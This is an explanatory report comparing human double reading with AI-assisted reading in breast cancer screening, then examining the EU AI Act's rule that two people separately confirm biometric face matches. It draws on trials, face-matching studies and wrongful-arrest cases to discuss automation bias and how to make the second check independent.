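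*Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* covers 99,013 Dutch mammograms, each read by two people who did not know each other's opinion. The first readers found 616 cancers. The second readers recalled another 612 women, of whom 82 had cancer. Per 1,000 women, the second reader added 0.8 cancers and about 5 false alarms.

Finding one more cancer took about 1,200 readings by a second reader. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening in multiple workflow settings* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) cites an average of 59 seconds per reading, which makes about 20 hours of work. Many programmes struggle to staff those hours. The UK has 30% fewer clinical radiologists than it needs, according to *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026).

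Most of the delay is time in a queue. At two London screening services, a scan typically waited 2.1 days for its first human reading (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*). Arbitration can add to the delay. A breast clinic in Bath held its consensus meeting once a week (Frost, Dalgleish and colleagues, *Meeting Abstracts from the British Society of Breast Radiology Annual Scientific Meeting 2022*). If cases arise evenly through the week, they wait an average of three and a half days for such a meeting. Studies of AI in screening mostly report the number of readings, not waiting times, so it is unclear how long women wait for the second reading.

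### The Swedish MASAI trial

MASAI, the first randomised trial of AI in breast screening, compared using two readers with using AI to decide whether a scan got one reader or two. According to *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025), a computer randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites to one arrangement or the other between April 2021 and December 2022, after a radiographer had taken the images. The women and radiographers did not know the assignment, but the 16 radiologists did, and they rolled a die before each session to choose which group's scans to read.

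In the AI group, a commercial program called Transpara gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. Its makers had set it to give each score to about a tenth of scans. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, which made up 7.2% of the total.

Readers could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 or more, the program also marked suspicious areas, but readers were told to look at the scan themselves before turning on the marks. Hernström and colleagues hoped that the scores would create a "beneficial bias", making readers more alert to cancer in high-risk scans and less likely to raise false alarms over low-risk ones. The program flagged roughly the riskiest 1% of scans, and readers were supposed to recall those women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. Readers did not simply follow the AI, and recalled only 39% of the flagged women.

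Radiologists found 338 cancers among 53,043 women screened with AI and 262 among 52,872 screened without it. The detection rate was 29% higher with AI, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. The table gives the trial's results as rates per 1,000 women.

| Per 1,000 women | Two readers | One or two readers with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Readings by radiologists | 2,075 | 1,155 |
| Cases sent to a consensus meeting | 37 | 38 |
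| Women recalled | 19.4 | 20.9 |
| Cancers found | 5.0 | 6.4 |
| False alarms | 14.5 | 14.6 |
| Cancers appearing between screenings | 1.76 | 1.55 |

The 1,155 readings in the AI group consist of 1,000 first readings, 72 second readings of high-risk scans, 7 second readings of scans that the AI failed to score, and two readings for each of the 38 consensus cases. Compared with double reading, this saves 920 readings per 1,000 women, or about 15 hours at 59 seconds each. The programme also finds 1.4 more cancers and raises almost the same number of false alarms.

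Some of the 76 extra cancers in the AI group may not have needed treatment. Of these, 23 were in situ, meaning they had not spread into the surrounding tissue, and some in situ cancers never do. However, the AI group did not have more of the lowest-grade in situ cancers, which are the least dangerous.

The last row of the table gives the trial's main result, which took two more years of follow-up. Interval cancers are those diagnosed between a clear screening result and the next screening. Some were visible on the earlier scan, while others were too small to see or had not yet formed. If AI had made readers miss dangerous tumours, more interval cancers should have appeared.

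Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*, found 12% fewer interval cancers (those diagnosed between screening rounds) in the AI group. That difference could easily be due to chance, since the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers had decided beforehand to count screening with AI as no worse if they could rule out a 20% increase, and they narrowly did. Screening with AI found 80.5% of the cancers diagnosed by the end of follow-up, compared with 73.8% with two readers.

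This is strong evidence for the whole arrangement, but it does not show how much each change contributed, because readers had risk scores and marks as well as fewer colleagues. Readers of scans that scored 9 or less also knew that nobody would check after them. In the hospital trial of medicine checks, less experienced nurses made more effort in that situation, and these readers may have done the same.

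### Choosing which scans get two people

MASAI cut about 92% of second readings but kept them for the scans most likely to show cancer. A programme that dropped the second reader entirely, without using AI, would miss about 0.8 more cancers per 1,000 women, going by the Dutch figures.

The German PRAIM study shows why this works. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) followed 461,818 women at 12 sites that all used two readers. Radiologists could choose for each scan whether to use software that tagged more than half of all scans as normal. If a radiologist cleared a scan that the software rated highly suspicious, an alert marked the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to look again.

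In the control group, neither reader used the AI viewer, but the software still scored the scans. Radiologists found only 25 cancers among the 107,164 scans it classed as normal, compared with 1,177 among the other 93,915. If second readers account for 12% of the cancers found in both sets of scans, as they did in the Dutch study overall, they would have to read about 36,000 of the "normal" scans to find one more cancer, but only about 680 of the others. These figures combine two countries and leave out cancers that both readers missed, but the difference is large enough that the exact share hardly matters.

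PRAIM also provides some evidence for using AI to assist two readers. When at least one reader used it, pairs found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 when neither did, and recalled women at about the same rate. The AI's alerts led to 204 of the cancers found. But these rates depend on a large statistical correction, because the two groups were not alike. Some radiologists used the AI viewer to read the scans tagged normal, then switched to other software for the harder ones. Staff of Vara, the company that makes the AI, also co-wrote the study. MASAI's result is more convincing because it assigned women at random.

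Eisemann and colleagues also calculated that if nobody read the scans that the AI tagged normal, radiologists would do 57% fewer readings and the detection rate would still be 16.7% higher than with ordinary double reading. The programme would miss the 20 cancers that radiologists in the AI group found among those scans. In MASAI, at least one person read every scan, so its results do not show whether it is safe to leave some scans to the AI alone.

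### AI in the second reader's place

British researchers have tested a different arrangement, in which AI reads every scan as the second reader and people arbitrate when it disagrees with the first reader. Warren and colleagues took old scans of 50,000 women from two London centres, replaced the original second reading with one by Google's AI, and had 22 readers arbitrate the disagreements. The researchers knew which women had developed cancer in the three years or so after their scans.

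After arbitration, one reader with AI did about as well as two readers at detecting cancers and avoiding false alarms. Using AI cut screening readings by 46%, after accounting for the 8.7% of scans that the AI could not process and two people had to read. But arbitrations rose by 22% at the centre that reviewed every proposed recall, and by 142%, from 39 to 94 per 1,000 women, at the centre that reviewed only disagreements.

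Assuming that an arbitration takes five times as long as a reading, Warren and colleagues found that total reading time fell by 36% to 44%. Even at the centre with the larger increase, an arbitration would have to take about 18 times as long as a reading to cancel the saving. But total hours may not be the main constraint. Kelly and colleagues point out that some services let radiographers read scans but not arbitrate, so this use of AI could reduce radiographers' work while overloading the staff who arbitrate.

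Arbitration also removed most of the AI's advantage. Before arbitration, the first reader and the AI together had flagged 32% of the women who later developed an interval cancer, compared with 15% for two human readers. After arbitration, the figures were 9% and 6%. In all, arbitrators dismissed 93 cancers that the AI had flagged. They had some reason to, since the AI had marked the wrong place in 36 of the 84 cases where the tumour's position was known. They also rightly decided against recalling 2,307 of the 3,124 healthy women the AI had flagged.

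Kelly and colleagues used the same AI in a study of 115,973 women and estimated that replacing the second reader with it would raise the number of cancers found by 17.7%. But they did not have people arbitrate the new disagreements, and Warren's results suggest that human arbitration would remove much of the gain.

The researchers also ran the AI at two London services without letting it affect care. It finished reading a typical scan within 18 minutes, long before the first human reader did. At first, it flagged 11% of women for recall at one service and 12% at the other, compared with 4% and 5% for the first human readers. They had set its threshold using scans from 2016, and both the women screened and the equipment had changed since. Raising the threshold brought the rates down to 7% and 10%. Without that correction, a live service would have sent its arbitrators far more cases than planned.

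In Aberdeen, de Vries and colleagues used AI as a third reader instead. Two people read each scan and settled any disagreement without seeing the AI's result. If they cleared a woman whom the AI had flagged for recall, other readers looked again. Among 10,889 women, this led to 1,345 further reviews. These found 11 more cancers, including four that arbitrators had already seen and dismissed. That is about 120 reviews per extra cancer, compared with 1,200 for the Dutch second readers, though each review involved two or three people. Most reviews took no more than 30 seconds.

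Using the AI as a third reader added 6% to the workload. De Vries and colleagues calculated that if the AI also replaced the second reader whenever it and the first reader both cleared a scan, the number of readings would fall by up to 31% overall, and the programme would still detect the 11 extra cancers. The University of Glasgow's *Pioneering study finds AI increases cancer detection by more than 10 percent* reports that AI could cut the time to notify affected women from 14 days to 3. A fast AI reading helps only if people act on it quickly, for example by reading the most suspicious scans first.

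Euronews' *Can AI help detect breast cancer faster?* (2026) reported that a much larger British trial was about to start in November 2026. Yesil's *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial* (2026) says the trial will test whether AI can replace the second reader for 700,000 women at 30 sites. The Royal College of Radiologists' *'Real potential but not a quick fix'* welcomes the trial but warns that it will not meet the immediate need for more radiologists.

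### Wrong suggestions

Experiments with deliberate errors show how far a wrong suggestion can mislead a radiologist. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes one in which Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on a standard scale from normal to highly suspicious. Each mammogram came with a rating supposedly suggested by an AI, and 12 of the 40 suggestions in the main part of the test were wrong.

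*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a smaller 2025 experiment with brain scans. Nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels) with and without AI. The table shows how they rated scans on which the AI had falsely marked an aneurysm.

| Readers' experience | Mammograms rated correctly, right suggestion | Mammograms rated correctly, wrong suggestion | Brain scans rated unremarkable, no AI | Brain scans rated unremarkable, false AI mark |
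|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

Experience helped in both experiments, but it fully protected readers only in the second, where each row is based on 30 readings. In the first, even very experienced radiologists misread more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion.

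The mammogram figures probably exaggerate the danger in a clinic. They compare wrong suggestions with right ones, which may have raised the scores in the first column. A wrong rating also does not always mean a missed cancer, because the scale has several steps. Still, 14 of MASAI's 16 radiologists had more than five years' experience reading screening scans, so a programme with newer staff might not match its results.

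Readers can also trust an AI too little. In Warren's experiment, 15 of the 21 readers who answered a survey afterwards only "somewhat trusted" the AI. Training readers simply to be more sceptical may prevent some false alarms but also lead them to dismiss more real cancers.

### Two readers who see the same AI output

Even without AI, two readers often miss the same cancers. In *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening*, an older Dutch study, a single radiologist found 63.9% of cancers and pairs found 68.6%. If the two readers' misses had been independent, pairs would have found 87%. Some tumours are hard for anyone to see, and some interval cancers may not have been visible at all.

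Seeing the same AI output gives two readers another reason to make the same mistake, even if they don't talk or see each other's answers. In Dratsch's experiment, very experienced radiologists were wrong on 17.7% of scans when the suggestion was right and 54.5% when it was wrong. If nothing else links their errors, two such radiologists would both be wrong on about 3% of scans with a right suggestion and about 30% with a wrong one.

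No large trial appears to have measured this effect directly. In MASAI, both readers of a high-risk scan saw the same score and could turn on the same marks. The lower rate of interval cancers suggests that any shared errors did not outweigh the benefits, though they could still matter for particular kinds of tumour. Radiologists in the AI group found more cancers overall but fewer invasive lobular cancers (31, compared with 40 in the two-reader group), which can be hard to see on a mammogram. Chance could explain that gap, and Hernström and colleagues cite an earlier study that found no sign of the AI scoring these tumours too low.

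Another hint comes from the scans that PRAIM's AI tagged normal. Radiologists found 0.13 cancers per 1,000 of these scans when at least one of them used the AI viewer, and 0.23 when neither did. A gap that large would arise by chance about 6% of the time. Readers also spent a median of 16 seconds on scans with the tag and 30 on scans with neither a tag nor an alert. They may have trusted the AI, or the tagged scans may have been easier to read. But pairs with AI recalled slightly more of the women whose scans had the tag than pairs without it did. The radiologists' habit of switching software could also have moved some cancers from one group to the other.

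Programmes can limit shared errors by changing when readers see the AI's output. The German alert appeared only after a reader had cleared the scan, and the Aberdeen readers saw no AI output until double reading was over. MASAI deliberately showed readers the risk score first and still had good results, so withholding the output at first is not clearly better for patients.

PRAIM included 107,769 women for whom both readers used the AI viewer and 152,970 for whom only one did, but its main results combine the two groups. Comparing them could show whether a reader without AI catches errors that two readers with AI would both make. But the radiologists chose when to use the viewer, so a convincing answer would require a trial that randomly assigns AI to both readers, one or neither.

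## The European rule that two people confirm a biometric match

The European Union has made a second checker compulsory for one type of AI, whereas breast screening programmes chose to use two readers. Article 14(5) of the EU's AI Act covers systems that identify people from a distance, for instance by comparing a face on CCTV with a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule takes effect in December 2027, and governments can exempt police and border authorities from it.

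Article 14(5) requires two people to check the same match and blocks any action unless both confirm it. In German breast screening, by contrast, a scan goes to review if even one reader finds it suspicious. The European rule protects people whom the system has wrongly matched, but it also causes more correct matches to be dropped.

### Which systems need two people

The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the rule's text as amended in July 2026. Both people need "the necessary competence, training and authority". The system's maker must either build in the safeguard or specify what the user must do. The article does not specify what the two people should examine, how long they should take or whether one may see the other's answer.

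Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 17*, a law firm's copy of part of the Act's preamble, defines remote biometric identification as identifying people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing their biometric data with a database. The European Commission's *Biometrics* page lists examples. Two people must confirm a match when a stadium searches its camera footage for offenders after an incident, or when a broadcaster uses software to find public figures in its archive. The rule does not cover unlocking a phone with a face, or checking fans against a blacklist as they step up to a camera at a stadium gate, because the fans take part. Biometric Update's *New compromise on AI Act redefines biometric recognition conditions* reports that governments put the word "remote" back into the draft in 2022 after realising that the Act would otherwise cover fingerprints.

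The exception applies to law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, wherever EU or national law considers the two-person check disproportionate. Without such a law, police still need two people to confirm a match. Future of Life Institute's *Article 14* also gives the Act's definition of law enforcement, which includes work that others do on the authorities' behalf. A government can therefore remove the second check where a mistake may lead to an arrest or a deportation, although a broadcaster can never avoid it. Police would still be barred from taking a decision that harms someone's legal position based only on the system's output, but one officer's check might satisfy that requirement.

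The rule was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law that came into force six days earlier postponed it to 2 December 2027 without changing its wording. According to the text in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), systems already in use by the new date come under the rule only if their design later changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

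### Burden and delay

The Commission's first draft, in 2021, already required two people. National governments later added the word "separately" and the exception for police and borders, and the European Parliament added the requirement for competence and training. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 73* explains that the rule exists because a wrong match can have significant consequences for the person concerned. It adds that the check should not cause "unnecessary burden or delays", that one of the two people may be the system's operator, and that it could be enough for the system to log both verifications automatically.

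How much a delay matters depends on whether the person is still in front of the camera. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5* lists the purposes for which police may identify people in public places in real time: finding missing people and victims of crimes such as abduction, preventing an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and locating suspects in serious crimes. A court or independent authority must normally authorise each use beforehand, though Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 35* allows police to start without permission in an emergency. Waiting for authorisation delays the start of the search, but once the system raises an alert, even a few seconds matter because the person may leave the camera's view.

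The check can be quick. In an experiment in *Two Out of Three Ain't Bad* (Carragher and Hancock, 2026), volunteers took about 8 seconds to compare two photographs. Someone walking at 1.4 metres per second covers about 11 metres in that time, or about 22 metres if two reviewers work one after the other. If both look at once, the delay is the time the slower one takes. But if the second reviewer has to be found first, the person being checked may have left the station. The main burden in live use is therefore keeping a second person on duty through hours with few alerts, which is also the kind of work that makes people inattentive.

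Investigators can wait an hour for a second reviewer to check a match from footage of last week's burglary. The burden in such cases is skilled labour, because a forensic laboratory may spend days or weeks on one comparison. Some searches of recorded footage are also urgent, such as a search for a kidnapper's face in an hour-old recording.

The right rule also depends on the planned action. Requiring both reviewers to agree makes sense before an arrest. When police are looking for an abducted child and would only send an officer to take a closer look, acting as soon as either reviewer sees a match would miss fewer children. Article 14(5) doesn't distinguish between these cases, although a government could use the exception to do so.

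### One reviewer and two

According to *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, the average person gets 10–30% of comparisons wrong when matching strangers' faces, depending on the test. Carragher and Hancock showed 113 untrained people 80 pairs of photographs, half of them of the same person, with no time limit. Individuals were right 81.8% of the time. When the researchers averaged the ratings of two people who had worked alone, the figure rose to 84.9%.

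The European rule requires each reviewer to confirm the match, rather than averaging their judgments. The last row of the table estimates the effect of this requirement by squaring the single reviewer's rates, which assumes that the two reviewers' errors are independent.

| | Correct matches confirmed | Wrong matches confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 85.0% | 21.3% |
| Two reviewers, ratings averaged | 89.9% | 20.0% |
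| Two reviewers who must both confirm | 72% | 4.5% |

The averaged pairs confirmed nearly as many wrong matches as one person did. This is partly because people became more inclined to answer "same" as they repeated the test, and one member of each pair contributed answers from the second round. Requiring both people to confirm should be much better at preventing wrong matches, but it would also reject another 13 of every 100 correct ones.

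The estimate of 4.5% is optimistic. Two people's ratings had a correlation of 0.54, but a rough calculation from their accuracy suggests it would be about 0.4 if they had only the right answer in common. Both people therefore probably misjudge some of the same faces. The true figure is probably between 4.5% and the single reviewer's 21.3%.

Even two independent reviewers may not be enough when most alerts are false. Suppose only 10 of every 100 alerts are correct. One reviewer would confirm 8.5 correct matches and about 19 wrong ones, so 31% of the confirmed matches would be right. Two independent reviewers would both confirm about 7 correct matches and 4 wrong ones, raising the share to 64%. More than a third of the matches confirmed by both would still identify the wrong person.

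Searches after the event can be harder, because the software may return a list of people who all look alike. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, a 2015 study by David White and colleagues, reviewers gave the right answer for about half of the faces they searched for. *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition* reports 46% for students on a similar test, 69% for forensic examiners and 76% for "super-recognisers" (only seven were tested), who have an exceptional natural ability to recognise faces. The Act's requirement for competence may therefore matter as much as the number of people who check a match.

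### Two examiners, or one examiner and an algorithm

In many face-matching studies, reviewers rate how much two photographs look like the same person, and accuracy is measured by the area under the curve, or AUC. This is the chance that a reviewer rates a random pair of photographs of the same person higher than a random pair showing different people, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect reviewer scores 1. The AUC shows how well a reviewer tells the two kinds of pair apart, but not how many wrong matches they would confirm, because that also depends on how sure they need to be before saying yes.

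Phillips, Yates and colleagues (2018), in *Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms*, gave professionals three months to judge whether 20 very difficult pairs of face images showed the same person. Twelve pairs did and eight did not, so there are 96 ways to compare a same-person pair with a different-person pair. The median forensic examiner scored 0.93, equivalent to rating the same-person pair as more likely to be the same person in about 89 of those 96 comparisons. Students, who did the test in one session, had a median of 0.68. The best of four algorithms scored 0.96.

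The researchers then averaged each examiner's ratings with the algorithm's scores. One examiner with the best algorithm reached a median of 1.0, significantly better than two examiners. It took four examiners to reach the same median without an algorithm. But the benefit depended on the quality of the algorithm. Two less accurate ones helped an examiner about as much as a second examiner did, and the oldest didn't help at all.

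This is not quite an argument for replacing one of the two people with software, because under Article 14(5) an algorithm has already produced the possible match. The relevant question is whether an algorithm with two people does better than an algorithm with one. The 2018 test did not include that comparison, and with a median already at 1.0 it had little room to show a gain. The examiners also never saw the algorithm's answer, whereas a person reviewing an alert knows the system's result.

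Phillips, Jeckeln and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the power of partnership*, reanalysed the 2018 results together with an earlier test, in which 73 people had 30 seconds for each of 84 pairs. Using average AUC as the measure of accuracy, they found that combining two judgements helps when both partners are about equally accurate and can reduce accuracy when they are not.

| | 30-second test | 2018 test |
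|---|---|---|
| Algorithm alone | 0.947 | 0.958 |
| Two people paired at random | 0.946 | 0.874 |
| Two people in the best possible pairings | 0.973 | 0.961 |
| One person and the algorithm | 0.962 | 0.944 |
| One person and the algorithm, leaving out the weakest people | 0.969 | 0.975 |

In the 2018 test, adding a person to the algorithm lowered the average AUC from 0.958 to 0.944. A minority of poor reviewers caused the drop, since the median combination scored 0.969, above the algorithm alone. People who were less accurate than the algorithm still improved its results if their AUC was within 0.092 of the algorithm's in the first test and within 0.188 in the second.

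The researchers chose the best pairings and the cut-off for weak reviewers using the same answers they then scored, so an employer who had to choose pairs in advance would probably do less well. The algorithms also date from 2015 and 2017. As algorithms improve, fewer reviewers will be accurate enough to improve the result when their answers are averaged with the algorithm's. A reviewer with a veto, by contrast, can block a false match however accurate the algorithm usually is, but will also block some true ones. Phillips and colleagues cite experiments in which people supervising a face recognition system made it less accurate by overruling correct answers, even though they knew it was generally better than they were.

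### Reviewers who know the suggested answer

Reviewers can also agree too readily. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, asked 376 volunteers to judge 12 difficult pairs of faces and analysed the answers of 343. Some volunteers saw only the faces. Others also saw a label, "same person" or "different people", and were told that either a computer or another person had made that decision. Each pair was labelled "same person" for half of these volunteers and "different people" for the other half.

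| Label | Correct matches accepted | Wrong matches accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 19% |
| "Same person" | 72% | 25% |
| "Different people" | 66% | 17% |

The volunteers could tell faces apart about equally well with and without labels, but the labels changed how much resemblance the volunteers needed before answering "same". A label had the same effect whether it supposedly came from a computer or a person, although volunteers more often said they distrusted other people's ability to identify someone than a computer's. Hiding the algorithm's answer from a second reviewer therefore achieves little if that reviewer can see the first reviewer's verdict.

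Poor images probably make this worse. *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions* found that labels swayed people more when masks covered part of the face. Accuracy with labels fell from 79–81% without masks to 63–70% with masks. Many CCTV images show no more of the face than a photo of someone in a mask.

### The arrest of Robert Williams

In October 2018 a man stole watches from a shop in Detroit. Michigan State Police ran a still from the shop's video through face recognition software, and an examiner sent Detroit police an old driving-licence photograph of Robert Williams as a possible lead. The examiner's report included a warning in capital letters that this was not a positive identification. Detectives put the photograph in a line-up of six and showed it to a security contractor who had seen the thief only in the video. The contractor picked out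 Williams. In January 2020 police arrested Williams, who was innocent, at home in front of his family and held him for about 30 hours.

A log of this case could have listed two human checks, by the examiner and the contractor, but the second added almost nothing. The software had searched millions of photographs for someone who resembled the man in the video, so a person who compared the line-up with the same video was likely to choose Williams. Asking him where he had been that day would have been a new test, but nobody did so before the arrest. In a 2024 settlement, Detroit police agreed not to arrest anyone solely because of a face recognition result, or because of a line-up that follows directly from one.

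Knowing the suspect may not help much either. In Maryland in 2022, police matched Alonzo Sawyer to footage of an assault on a bus driver, and a probation officer who had met Sawyer only twice confirmed the identification. Sawyer, who was also innocent, spent nine days in jail.

### What "separately" has to mean

On the weakest reading of Article 14(5), it is enough for one person to click "confirm", a colleague to see this and click too, and the system to log both. By Howard's figures, two reviewers who both see the label "same person" but otherwise err independently would together accept about 6% of wrong matches (0.25 × 0.25), compared with just under 4% (0.19 × 0.19) without labels. Real reviewers may rely on the system more heavily, because its suggestions are usually more accurate than Howard's labels, which were wrong half the time.

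For the second check to add information, each reviewer should record an answer before seeing the other's verdict or the algorithm's score. They should not confer first, because two people who discuss a face until they agree produce only one judgement. If their recorded answers differ, the rule forbids anyone to act on the match.

If the second reviewer receives only cases that the first has confirmed, they can infer the first reviewer's verdict even when it is hidden. The second reviewer should therefore also get cases that the first rejected, along with some planted pairs known to show different people. At 8 seconds each, 100 planted pairs would take a reviewer about 13 minutes. Reviewers could do them during quiet periods in real-time work, and the results would show who is accurate enough for the job. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025)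 describes a range of ways to test oversight, from simple checklists to costly experiments that measure whether it works. A log showing that two people clicked to confirm a match would satisfy a checklist, but checking whether the second reviewer catches mistakes takes a test such as planted pairs.

Two people who work separately can still be misled by the same blurred picture. Where time allows, the second should use different evidence, such as another photograph of the suspect, the person's height or their whereabouts at the time. This is easier in a search after the event than in a busy station, where the quickest independent check may be for an officer to stop the person and ask for identification. But stopping someone is an action based on the match, so under Article 14(5) two people must confirm the match first, unless the exception applies.
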